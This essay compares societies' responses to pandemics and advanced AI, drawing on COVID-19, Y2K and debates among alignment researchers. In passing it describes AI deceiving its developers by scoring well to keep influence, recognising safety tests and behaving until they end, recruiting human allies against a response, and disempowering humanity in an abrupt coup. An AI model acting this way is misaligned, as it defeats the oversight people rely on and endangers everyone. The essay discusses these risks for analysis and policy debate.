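# What makes a catastrophic risk easier or harder for societies to respond to: pandemics and advanced AI compared

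## Five features of a danger, and the argument that produced the list

A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill or disempower a large share of humanity, or do lasting damage to civilisation. Nuclear war and severe pandemics are familiar examples, and many researchers now add advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments treat these dangers differently. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response was a group of outside experts who reviewed the handling of COVID-19 for the World Health Organization (WHO). In *COVID-19* (2021), the Panel counted at least 11 high-level commissions that had advised governments on pandemics since the 2009 influenza pandemic. Governments never acted on most of the advice. The Panel concluded that states had never given pandemics the attention they gave to war, terrorism or economic instability.

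Societies act early against some dangers and late against others. This must be partly because societies differ, since some governments are more competent than others and some publics trust their governments more. The nature of the danger may also matter. Even a mediocre government may cope with a threat that people can easily picture and that has a cheap remedy, while a good government might fail against a threat that lacks those properties.

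Responding to a danger takes four steps. Somebody has to notice the danger, and enough people then have to agree that it is real. The society has to act while action still helps, and keep acting after the first alarm fades. A society can succeed at one step and still fail at the next, as the first months of COVID-19 showed.

### COVID-19 up to March 2020

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus that was new to medicine in 2019. Two related viruses had already caused deadly outbreaks. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in China in November 2002, but WHO received its first report only on 10 February 2003, according to Stenseth, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic*. SARS hit east and south-east Asia hardest and cost the world economy an estimated 60 billion dollars. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) reached South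 Korea in 2015, where it infected 185 people and killed 38. The country lost 2.6 billion dollars in tourism and spent another billion on the response.

The dates below come from the Independent Panel's chronology and from the log that WHO (2020) kept of its own actions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan, China, send a sample from a puzzling pneumonia patient to a private laboratory |
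| 31 December 2019 | WHO learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases in the city |
| 11 January 2020 | The genetic sequence of the virus becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts state on national television that the virus passes from person to person |
| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown, with 830 reported cases and 25 deaths; WHO's emergency committee splits evenly on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency |
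| 30 January | WHO declares the emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 4 February | WHO's head urges governments to prepare while cases outside China number only 176 |
| 7 March | Confirmed cases worldwide pass 100,000 |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

Detection went fairly well. WHO heard of the outbreak by three routes on the same day: a query from Taiwan's disease-control agency, an alert on an outbreak-monitoring website, and a public bulletin spotted by WHO's China office. Stenseth and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese state institutes, contrast this with the three months that SARS took, and credit Chinese officials with informing WHO promptly. In the Panel's account, more of the credit belongs to outsiders who were reading Chinese news and public notices.

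Agreement and action came much later. A handful of governments took measures before they had a confirmed case, but most waited until March, when they saw hospitals filling at home or abroad. The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It said governments delayed because they did not grasp the threat or know what to do about it, and because waiting seemed to have fewer drawbacks than acting while the severity of the threat remained uncertain.

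Waiting was harmful because cases multiplied quickly. WHO had recorded 100,000 cases by 7 March and more than a million by 4 April. A tenfold rise in 28 days means that cases doubled in a little over eight days. At that rate, a government that delays a decision by four weeks faces ten times as many cases when it decides.

### What people fear from advanced AI

At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents that carry out long chains of steps on a computer without a person directing each one. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Those companies' methods for alignment, which means making the systems pursue what their makers intend, are still imperfect.

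The two main fears about such systems are misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, such as by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is mostly about loss of control. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that this was much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive physical technologies. He wrote that the disempowerment might look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for anyone to resist.

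How much time people would have to react depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the rise from useful AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI. A slow takeoff lasts years, and weaker systems come into wide use first. Christiano had earlier defined a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the usual rate. In the 2022 post he expected the passage from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisably transformed world to take years rather than decades, with a real chance that it would take only months.

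A slow takeoff allows time for warning shots, which are harmful events short of catastrophe that show a larger danger is real. Christiano thought that even with these warnings, a strong consensus might not form until AI systems already posed a meaningful risk to human survival each year.

### The exchange of June 2022

Christiano wrote the post in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of AI, who had just published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. Christiano listed 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. Most of the disagreements concern technical matters and Yudkowsky's degree of confidence. The two were closer on how societies behave under threat. Christiano wrote that even if everyone agreed AI was dangerous, there was a good chance the world would respond "in a totally unproductive way". In 2019 he had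 thought the odds were about even that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, but COVID-19 had lowered his estimate.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he agreed with Christiano's statement as written, but that the same pandemic gave him hope. Governments' first reactions had ranged from highly incompetent, as in the United States, to quite competent, as in Taiwan. He added that he had seen up close how governments make decisions. When another commenter objected that Taiwan was an unusual case, Kulveit said that Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland had also done mostly sensible things early on. He roughly estimated that a good early response was one to two standard deviations above the median. If that is literally true and responses follow a bell curve, between one government in six and one in forty-four would do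 at least that well. He conceded that almost everyone later made mistakes with vaccines, rapid tests and contact tracing.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design of digital money and for his work on decision theory, asked what separated the good performers from the bad. He recalled reading that experience with SARS had mattered a great deal, and he suspected that the successes depended on advantages that would be missing with AI. He then listed things that had made COVID-19 an easier challenge than AI. He said the list might be a tangent, but he was posting it because he had already written it.

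### The five features

In plain words, and with an example of each for a virus and for AI, the list runs as follows.

1. People can picture how the danger works and what might stop it. A respiratory virus travels from one person to another, so it makes sense to most people that distance or a mask would help. The mechanics of an AI danger are harder to describe. Developers train a system by adjusting it until it scores well on its tasks, and a very capable system might score well because it shares their aims or, as Christiano pointed out, because good scores let it keep its influence. The scores alone do not tell the developers which.

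2. People have met something like it before. SARS and MERS came from close relatives of the COVID-19 virus, and humanity has centuries of experience with epidemics in general. No society has yet lived through a lasting loss of control to AI systems.

3. Cheap and effective countermeasures exist. A countermeasure is any action that lowers the chance of a danger or the harm it does. Wei Dai's examples for COVID-19 were high-quality masks for everyone and closed borders. Safety tests and a pause in training are among the countermeasures for AI, and so is the plain decision not to build very powerful systems. That last one, in Christiano's judgement, would take a kind of cooperation between states that has often failed even when the temptation to break ranks was much smaller.

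4. The danger has no aims and cannot fight back intelligently. A virus mutates, and the variants that spread best become common, but no variant studies a quarantine plan and looks for the gap in it. An AI system might recognise a safety test and behave well until the test is over. A threat of this kind, one that has aims, observes the defence and adapts to it on purpose, is a strategic threat.

5. The danger raises fewer issues that divide people. COVID-19 raised plenty. Commenters under the same post were soon arguing over whether Australia's lockdowns had saved more than they cost, and some of them thought that counting deaths was already a biased way to put the question. Wei Dai's claim was that AI seems to bring all of these disputes and several more: how to weigh very long-term benefits against short-term costs, whether AI systems can be sentient and have rights, what values they should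 have, and who should control them.

### The danger and the society that faces it

A feature of the danger is the same for every society that faces it. The virus made no plans in either Taiwan or Italy, for example. Trust in government is a feature of the society, and it varies between countries facing the same threat. Wei Dai's list covers features of the danger, while most of the factors Kulveit gave to explain the differences between countries were features of the society. He named the availability of an adviser who understood the problem well when politicians became frightened, and how much people trusted institutions compared with the good sense of their neighbours. He also named technological capacity, a government's ability to do many things at short notice, and experience with SARS.

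The Independent Panel also emphasized the characteristics of the society responding to the danger. Before 2020, experts had scored countries on how well prepared they were for an epidemic, and the United States came first on one index. The rankings did not predict which countries would do well against COVID-19. The Panel thought the scores took too little account of political leadership, trust in institutions and the capacity to adapt quickly.

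These two kinds of feature call for different comparisons. In early 2020 every government faced practically the same virus, so comparing Taiwan with the United States can teach us a good deal about governments, and something about geography and luck, but very little about what makes one threat harder to respond to than another. Learning that requires comparing threats. Kulveit was comparing governments that faced one danger, while Wei Dai was comparing two dangers, only one of which had arrived. Both could be right about their own comparison, and it remains open which of the five features help or hinder the response to AI in the same way as they did in pandemics.

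Earlier experience is the only item on both men's lists, and it depends on both the danger and the country facing it. A danger may resemble older ones, but a particular country may not have lived through them. Deadly coronaviruses had spread before 2020, and one of them had killed 38 people in South Korea less than five years earlier, while most of Europe knew them mainly from the news.

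## The case that AI will be harder on every count

Early in the pandemic, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, compared the two risks in a post she described as fairly speculative, *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). Many people find a slow takeoff, in which AI improves over years, reassuring because institutions could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that institutions had the same three advantages with COVID-19 and that most failed to use any of them.

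### Three advantages that went unused

Krakovna granted that SARS provided some useful lessons for governments. But people could spread COVID-19 without having symptoms, which made finding and isolating the visibly ill much less effective. She expected a similar problem with AI, where a method for managing a weak system may fail on a stronger one with somewhat different properties. For instance, a safety test might work well until a system is capable enough to recognise it.

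Experts had warned for years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely, and Western governments then had at least a month to prepare while the virus was spreading in China. They could have bought protective equipment and built up testing, but most did neither. This worried Krakovna because the precautions were cheap, the risk was widely recognised, and anyone could imagine the harm. The dangers of advanced AI are less tangible and less well understood, so she expected governments to do no better with them.

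People were also slow to agree on the danger. As late as March 2020, some still called the virus overblown, or no worse than flu. Anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna saw the same irony in discussions of AI, where people who dismiss the danger seem prudent and those who want early action seem to be panicking. She also thought people might keep deciding that an ability doesn't count as real AI once a machine has it. In that case, general AI may arrive before there is any "fire alarm", meaning an event after which everyone accepts that it is time to worry.

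She was not sure that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless the world has more competent institutions by the time general AI arrives. Rapid change might replace institutions that cannot adapt with better ones, or it might break the old ones faster than anybody can build new ones.

Krakovna returned to the post after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. She still broadly endorsed it and had more examples. Britain had delayed a lockdown against the earlier Alpha variant because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas, and both Britain and Canada had responded to Omicron with travel bans when it was already spreading at home. But she believed that governments had generally moved faster against Omicron than against the original virus. That gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on warning signs that resemble earlier ones. She thought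 limited AI disasters might provide such practice. A full loss of control would not, because by definition people could no longer correct it.

She told a commenter that the pandemic had changed her view of AI risk only slightly, and that the response had mildly surprised her, given what she already thought of institutional competence. Wei Dai wrote under the same post that he had been pessimistic before COVID-19, and that the pandemic had mainly filled in the details of how coordination fails. The pandemic changed Christiano's view more, and he had lowered his odds because of it.

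### From an easier problem to a harder one

Krakovna's argument works even if AI is no harder to handle than a pandemic, since it is enough that the same institutions are in charge. Wei Dai's list of 2022 makes the outlook worse. If the median government did so badly against COVID-19, he asked, "what chance does it have against something much harder?" The full inference has three premises and a conclusion:

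1. Most governments responded badly to COVID-19.
2. AI is harder than COVID-19 on each of the five features.
3. These features largely govern how well a society responds to a danger.
4. Therefore a typical government will respond worse to AI than it did to COVID-19.

Wei Dai did not state the third premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Countries might succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with the danger, such as who is in office.

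Suppose that a good response becomes less likely whenever any one of the five features gets worse. If all five get worse and nothing else changes, a good response must become less likely, however much each feature matters. But without weights, the argument is fragile. If AI turns out to be easier on even one of these features, or on a sixth, somebody has to weigh the gains against the losses, and Wei Dai's list provides no way to do that.

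The conclusion is also only comparative. A government could respond worse to AI than it did to COVID-19 and still do well enough, if AI turned out to require less competence than the pessimists think. Predicting a disaster therefore requires a further claim about how competent governments need to be.

In a 2020 comment on Krakovna's post, Wei Dai predicted that AI risk would become politicised under the present political system, and that unaligned or otherwise dangerous AI systems would very easily find human "allies" who would help to prevent an effective response. In this scenario, two of the five features make each other worse. Many people opposed measures against COVID-19, but the virus did not seek them out or offer them anything. An AI system with aims of its own could exploit divisions that would have existed anyway by looking for people who profit from the system, are fond of it or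 believe it has rights, and giving them reasons to defend it.

Wei Dai was also gloomier than Krakovna about the remedy. He thought that making institutions more competent would require large and highly effective reforms of democratic politics. So many people already work on political dysfunction, he argued, that someone would have found and applied any easy fixes. Krakovna was pessimistic only if institutions failed to improve, while Wei Dai said he was simply pessimistic. She agreed that improving institutions is very hard. But she replied that a slow takeoff might offer a new way to do it, because people could use powerful but not fully general AI to help, though she could not tell how well that would work.

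### Pandemic policy as a practice run

Krakovna and Wei Dai mostly judged how governments behaved in an emergency. Nate Soares was more interested in what governments did once they had seen the damage. He was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. In early 2021 he was advising people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. He told them to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, because this was a practice run for AI. He described how it had gone in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, published in October 2022.

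Soares's main test was gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more harmful in order to study them. He thought a ban should have been easy to get. A pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, governments often fund the laboratories themselves, and few people gain from the work. He described the economic forces behind it as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". Yet he judged that the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". In October 2022 there was no prospect of a global ban, although the United States did restrict its own funding of such research in 2025. With AI, enormous economic forces favour rushing ahead, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is murkier and more abstract.

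One commenter, Fabian Schimpf, objected that most officials did not see COVID-19 as a warning shot. If the virus came from an animal, as the official account had it, then the pandemic revealed little about laboratory research, and governments had not ignored any lesson. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that governments were also neglecting vaccine technology, which protects people against natural viruses as well as engineered ones. He also argued that it takes only a small inference to get from a virus that may have leaked from a laboratory to one that certainly did. Getting from an early AI accident to a superintelligent system with the wrong goals takes a much larger one, so a government that fails to make the first inference is unlikely to make the second. Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, expected people to explain away an AI accident in much the same way, perhaps by deciding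 that one company had an evil chief executive.

Soares then took up two reasons people had given him for staying hopeful. One was that governments may not need to do anything very large or precise. He said he did not really understand this view, but guessed that its holders might expect AI to go well by default, so long as no regulator broke up a company just as it was about to solve alignment and no authoritarian regime got there first. A commenter called Mau offered a better version. Only a few countries make the equipment and chips that advanced AI depends on, so their governments could shape what everyone else does, at least for a time. Fewer governments would then have to act sensibly, though this does not make any of them more likely to do so.

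The other hope was that effective altruist advisers would hold much higher posts in twenty years and that governments would then listen to them. Effective altruists had been working on pandemic policy for only a few years, and most of their advisers were young. Soares had some sympathy with this, though he doubted that sane advisers make much difference. He asked why anyone should expect them to have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021. The hope also depends on their having twenty years before governments must respond to advanced AI, and only a quarter of that time has passed.

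A warning could even do harm. A member of MIRI's staff, writing in another online discussion, imagined a destructive AI accident in 2023 and guessed that there was an 85 per cent chance that it would have no major effect on humanity's prospects, a 12 per cent chance that it would make them a lot worse, and a 3 per cent chance that it would make them a lot better. These were rough guesses, which the staff member called unstable, but they made a major effect four times as likely to be harmful as helpful. New rules might mostly slow down the more careful developers, since the strictest regulation would probably come in the places that already took safety most seriously. Frightened people also reason badly, and some governments might conclude only that AI is powerful and that they should invest more in it. Yudkowsky and Soares were similarly pessimistic in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online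 supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence. They wrote that they would not be surprised if humanity met even a large and frightening warning with a minimal, unserious or disastrously counterproductive reaction.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) makes this pessimism specific by listing what it would take for an event to bring about an effective response. The event has to be likely to happen at all, and to happen early enough. It must also be sudden, visceral and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody needs to have a workable policy ready. COVID-19 was sudden and visceral, and it caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Yet societies have since done surprisingly little to protect themselves, for example by stocking protective equipment, monitoring waste water or making indoor air cleaner.

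The checklist suggests that even a pandemic started with the help of AI could fail as a warning about AI. Investigators have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might carry no sign of AI's role. Doctors and officials would probably use AI to fight the outbreak, which would give people a reason to want more AI. Attacks on power or water systems could also fail as warnings, because people may get used to them as they slowly become more common.

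Requiring an event to meet eight conditions makes failure look likely, almost whatever the conditions are. If an event had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each condition independently, it would meet all eight only about 17 per cent of the time. But the world may get many such events, and some of the conditions may help without being necessary. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* itself says that good policy might come through many small steps, although there is probably not enough time for them.

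### Where the critics disagree

Kulveit could accept the conclusion about typical governments, because his hope rested on the better responses, not the median one. That is some comfort, but while a good government could protect its own people from the virus by closing the border, this would not protect them from loss of control if a dangerous system were built elsewhere.

He did reject parts of the second premise. He denied that people had found the pandemic easy to picture, since many, including policymakers, badly misunderstood how fast cases would multiply. He also proposed a sixth feature, whether a risk threatens states themselves. COVID-19 killed people without threatening states, and some states even grew more powerful, but AI might threaten states and so get their attention. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who replied to Krakovna in 2020, also disputed the second premise, partly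 because he expected decision-makers to have years to deal with AI, rather than the weeks they had with the virus.

In a comment on Soares's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave the only viable counterargument to the third premise that he had heard. He argued that governments are big, diverse and erratic, and can be competent at one task while failing at another that is objectively easier. COVID-19 is a single example, so he saw some hope, which he tentatively put at 10 per cent. Mau gave the example of limiting nuclear weapons to a handful of countries. Governments have largely managed this, though it was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because states have much stronger reasons to want nuclear weapons. Another commenter replied that both superpowers had wanted to stop the spread and could pressure smaller states. AI research is far more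 useful and profitable than most of the military technologies that governments have failed to ban.

Governments' failure to ban gain-of-function research is evidence that they can't handle AI, but its strength depends on how often capable governments would fail in the same way. Suppose someone thinks governments are equally likely to be capable or incapable of handling AI. Suppose also that incapable governments would fail to ban the research 95 per cent of the time, and that capable ones, being erratic, would fail half the time. After seeing the failure, this person should raise their estimate of the chance that governments are incapable from 50 per cent to about 66 per cent, which is a real change but far from proof. If capable governments would almost never fail at something so easy, the same evidence would be much stronger. Much of the disagreement between Soares and Kokotajlo is about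 how often capable governments would fail.

It also matters whether anybody had really tried to change policy on gain-of-function research. Soares spoke of "valiant effort", but several readers asked which campaigns he meant. One commenter said that far more people at effective altruism conferences were interested in AI policy than in biological risks, and that even those interested in biological risks were not really working on gain-of-function research. If so, the practice run hardly took place, and its failure is weak evidence of what governments would do under serious pressure. Another commenter, Vaniver, took no comfort in this. If a movement so worried about catastrophe had passed over such an obvious policy, he saw less reason to trust its work on AI policy.

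Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, looked mainly to the big AI companies rather than to governments. He hoped a warning shot would change the behaviour of these companies, some of which already took the risk seriously. Thomas Larsen, who had a similar hope, put the chance of a warning shot at less than 10 per cent. He thought there was an 80 per cent chance that one would lead to more caution and more alignment research, and a 70 per cent chance that this would then be enough, which multiplies out to a little under 6 per cent overall. Habryka offered to bet against that 80 per cent estimate. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, put the chance of a warning shot at 75 per cent but thought it very unlikely to make the difference between doom and a good future. His estimates multiplied out to 0.66 per cent, which he still considered high for a chance of making a difference to AI risk.

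In defending Soares, Bensinger gave up the strongest claim about COVID-19. A critic had listed threats that governments had met with sensible or at least strong action, including the Y2K computer bug, leftover Soviet weapons and asteroid impacts. Bensinger accepted that governments sometimes do well, but argued that AI is much harder than anything they have ever achieved. He thought that resting much hope on governments would require clear signs that outsiders can make at least one of them perform better than any government on record. The aftermath of COVID-19 was perhaps the last good chance to look for such signs before AI arrives, and in his view none appeared. He still thought that small improvements were worth having, but that plans should depend on governments as little as possible.

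The pandemic is no longer the main evidence in this version of the argument, so Kokotajlo's complaint about relying on a single example is much weaker. The argument now depends almost entirely on how hard it is to make powerful AI systems safe. If it is as hard as Soares and Bensinger believe, a government that only matched its best past performance would still fail. If it is much easier, ordinary competence from a few governments might be enough, even if they did badly in 2020.

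## The case that societies respond better than this

Krakovna and Soares judged governments by how they had behaved in one crisis. A more hopeful argument starts with the many predicted disasters that never happened. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert (2016) argued that forecasters too often expect people to sleepwalk into a catastrophe, and so underrate how hard people work to avoid one when pressed, an error he called sleepwalk bias. His examples included Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, forecasts that the world would run short of resources, and the year-2000 computer bug. He thought most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not acted.

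### Warnings and predictions

Schubert gave two causes for the bias. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse warnings with predictions. A prediction is what a forecaster expects to happen, all things considered, while a warning is what they expect if nobody acts. "This dam will burst unless somebody repairs it" can be true even if the dam stands for another century, because somebody may repair it.

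A warning about what will happen if nobody acts can differ greatly from a prediction of what will happen. Suppose a catastrophe is 90 per cent likely if nobody acts and 5 per cent likely if people act well, and there is an 80 per cent chance that they will act well. The correct warning is then 90 per cent, while the correct prediction is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 5, or 22 per cent. Using the warning as a forecast would overstate the danger about fourfold.

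People who want action have a reason to blur the difference between a warning and a prediction. A warning is easy to dismiss because people expect some action to follow it, so a flat prediction of disaster may do more to change behaviour. If it does, the prediction is self-defeating, because it prompts the effort that makes it false. Schubert added that optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too. If the 22 per cent figure reassured people and the chance of their acting well fell from 80 to 40 per cent as a result, the risk would rise to 56 per cent.

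A warning that people heed also tends to look false afterwards, because the absence of a catastrophe looks the same whether people prevented it or it was never likely. To tell which is true, researchers have to find places where nobody acted, or examine the faults that people repaired.

One commenter compared Schubert's idea to a "law" proposed by the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert replied that his claim was weaker. He saw sleepwalk bias as one reason to think that forecasts of disaster are too gloomy, but said other reasons might outweigh it. Another commenter listed disasters that people had failed to avert despite having time, such as the First World War, which followed more than a month of diplomatic crisis, and the sinking of the Titanic, which took over two and a half hours. Schubert answered that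 people do sometimes sleepwalk, but less often than others expect. Nobody in the discussion had the data to check this. A third commenter suggested checking how a representative sample of predictions had turned out, but thought it would be hard.

Schubert later added some conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The catastrophe may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less pressing than immediate concerns. Conflicts may hinder the response, or each party may leave the work to others. The problem may also be technically harder than anyone first thought. He suggested that the danger from general AI might be hard to observe.

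### The year-2000 bug

Early programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. Many of their programs were still running in the 1990s. Sorting records, checking expiry dates and calculating elapsed time could all go wrong when the dates fell in different centuries. In 1999, a program could find the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99. In 2000, it would subtract 65 from 0 and get minus 65.

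Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international work on the Y2K bug, described some of the early failures in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). In 1992, a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class for four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". In 1997, Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and only 4 per cent of those, or about three, had a fault. But Kraft had to check all 832 to find them, which helps to explain why the repairs cost so much.

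The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that American government and business spent about 100 billion dollars on the problem. Estimates of worldwide spending ranged from 300 to 500 billion. The committee knew of hundreds of problems, including late Medicare payments, credit card customers billed twice and a spy satellite system that worked less well than usual. None caused serious disruption, and organisations fixed most of them quickly.

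John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's work on the Y2K bug, said soon afterwards that without the efforts of the previous two years "the world as we knew it would end". This was a warning in Schubert's sense, but nobody can test it on the United States, which did act. Italy is a better test. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) points out that the Italian body responsible for dealing with the bug first met in February 1999, and that its head thought only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British organisation advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany around the new year. Yet Italy had no evident trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had done little or nothing to prepare.

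Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the danger beforehand, concluded that most of the money was wasted. He thought organisations should have repaired essential systems and fixed the rest if they failed.

The Senate committee judged the spending necessary but admitted some surprise at how well other countries had done. It suggested that outsiders had known little about how much those countries depended on computers, and had underestimated how much repair work those countries did in the last two months of 1999. Countries that started late could use the tools and experience of those that started early. Multinational companies had also fixed their own sites and influenced the countries around them, and many organisations had extra staff ready to run things by hand. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* (2009) added that American systems were larger and more complex, so more could have gone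 wrong. It also said that Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States.

Quiggin objected that Italy was full of computers, and that if old programs were the danger, the countries with the oldest systems should have suffered most. He also argued that if countries could so easily benefit from each other's work, Australia could have done so too and saved much of the 12 billion Australian dollars it spent.

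Stephen Horn, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on the Y2K bug, took reassurance from private companies' spending. He argued in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) that no board of directors would have let a company squander hundreds of millions of dollars. But Quiggin argued that sensible managers could still waste money. A manager who advised waiting would get little credit for being right, and might face blame and a lawsuit if anything failed. Advising the company to check everything carried almost no risk, since an uneventful new year would look like proof of success.

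The tests at Chrysler and Kraft show that some Y2K faults were real and could have stopped factories. Italy's experience makes a general collapse look unlikely, even if the country had done nothing. People had also overestimated how many of the small chips built into machines would fail. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests pointed to 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. One expert told Slate that he thought 80 to 90 per cent of the money was well spent, but no government ever studied this thoroughly. Looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, Quiggin found that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

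Schubert's argument holds whether or not all the money was needed. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a danger before it had done much visible harm. If they spent too much, they overreacted, which is the opposite of sleepwalking. But few dangers are so well suited to early action. Everyone knew the date, engineers knew how to fix the problem, and a company that fixed its own systems protected itself even if others did nothing. With AI, nobody knows when the danger might arrive, and researchers do not yet know how to make very powerful systems safe. A careful company might also suffer from a disaster caused by another company's carelessness.

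### The range of responses to COVID-19

Kulveit found hope in the pandemic. He was arguing against people who thought a bad response to AI was overdetermined, meaning it had so many separate causes that removing one or two would make no difference. If this had been true of COVID-19, nearly all governments should have failed in the early months. Several did well, and a gap of one or two standard deviations suggested to him that a sensible response is within human reach. He thought this held even if Taiwan was exceptional, because humans still ran its response.

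The outcomes also differed greatly. A commenter defending Australia's record put its deaths by mid-2022 at 0.37 per thousand people, compared with 3.0 per thousand in the United States. Kulveit stressed that he was talking only about early responses. But one critic suspected that Australia had simply been willing to lock down regardless of the harm, a policy that happened to be right at first. If some governments succeeded because their habits suited this virus, the range of outcomes is weaker evidence of whether governments can judge a new danger well.

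Wei Dai pointed out that Kulveit's argument also depends on AI being about as hard to handle as COVID-19. Suppose that the responses of about 195 governments follow a bell curve, and that a good response to AI has to be one standard deviation better than a good response to COVID-19. If a good response to COVID-19 had to be at least one standard deviation above the median, about 31 governments would respond well to COVID-19 and four or five would respond well to AI. If it had to be at least two standard deviations above, four or five would respond well to COVID-19, and the expected number for AI would be about 0.25, so most likely none would.

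These numbers are based on the assumptions that governments act separately and that their competence is fixed. Kulveit doubted both. He thought the typical government responds to a new crisis by copying others, so one good response could spread, though a bad one could too. He also guessed that a well-informed person who became the US president's main adviser during an AI crisis could usually bring about a moderately sane response, if the president followed the advice closely.

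### How AI might be an easier problem

In his 2020 reply to Krakovna, Shah accepted that institutions had quite likely failed on a large scale against COVID-19. He doubted that they would fail in the same way during a slow takeoff, because he thought AI differed from the pandemic in three important ways.

Shah expected the causes of misalignment to be familiar by the time they became dangerous. COVID-19, by contrast, brought problems that governments had little experience with. In earlier epidemics, for instance, a country that ran short of masks could buy them from a country without the disease, but in 2020 every country needed masks at once. Shah thought the harm that misaligned AI systems can do would grow enormously, but the reasons for their misalignment would change much less, so researchers could study those reasons in weaker systems.

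A commenter called Raemon found this very surprising, since powerful AI would be completely unprecedented. Raemon also argued that governments had failed at parts of the pandemic they already understood. The US drug regulator had hampered efforts to expand testing, and hospitals had not begun to reuse protective equipment when a shortage was plainly coming. Governments had put off lockdowns for about three weeks even though simple arithmetic showed that they needed to act. If institutions fail even at familiar problems, making a problem familiar is not enough. Shah agreed that the objection weakened his point and edited his original comment to say so, but he did not think it affected his other two points.

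Shah also clarified that by "familiar" he meant familiar to people perhaps two years before the point of no return, when they would have systems much closer to the dangerous ones. He thought that, compared with what people knew in 2020, powerful AI would bring more new problems than COVID-19 had. Another commenter suggested that an AI system might learn to value humans, then discover that humans are made of atoms and no longer have a clear idea of what it is supposed to value. Weaker systems had not yet shown this problem. Shah expected either that it would not be a problem or that researchers would see it first in systems less general than humans.

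They could not agree on what it means to have met a problem before. Shah gave the example of an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect speed boosts instead of finishing the race. A lesson as narrow as "this training method fails in this game" will not help much with powerful AI. If the lesson is as broad as "AI systems sometimes do things people do not want", researchers have already met the whole alignment problem but are no closer to solving it. Shah's hope requires lessons between these two extremes, and he said he was not sure how to take the disagreement further.

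Prevention was another difference, because people could not stop new diseases from appearing and had to limit the damage, whereas a dangerous AI system exists only if somebody builds it. Krakovna replied that people can prevent some pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed that such measures make pandemics less likely, but thought current technology could not rule them out. He was willing to argue that the chance of human extinction in a slow takeoff was below 80 per cent, and probably below 50 per cent, because people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment proved impossible. But Raemon expected several companies to have similar technology by then, and thought some would be unable to slow down even if others did.

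### Whether there are still years to decide

The remaining difference was time. Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19. Shah thought this was probably too slow for a virus but would be more than fast enough for a slow takeoff, in which he expected governments to have several years for the important decisions. He cautioned, however, that without a sudden crisis, governments might never switch into the emergency mode that made them act quickly in 2020, and that any action they took might not be aimed at the risk of extinction.

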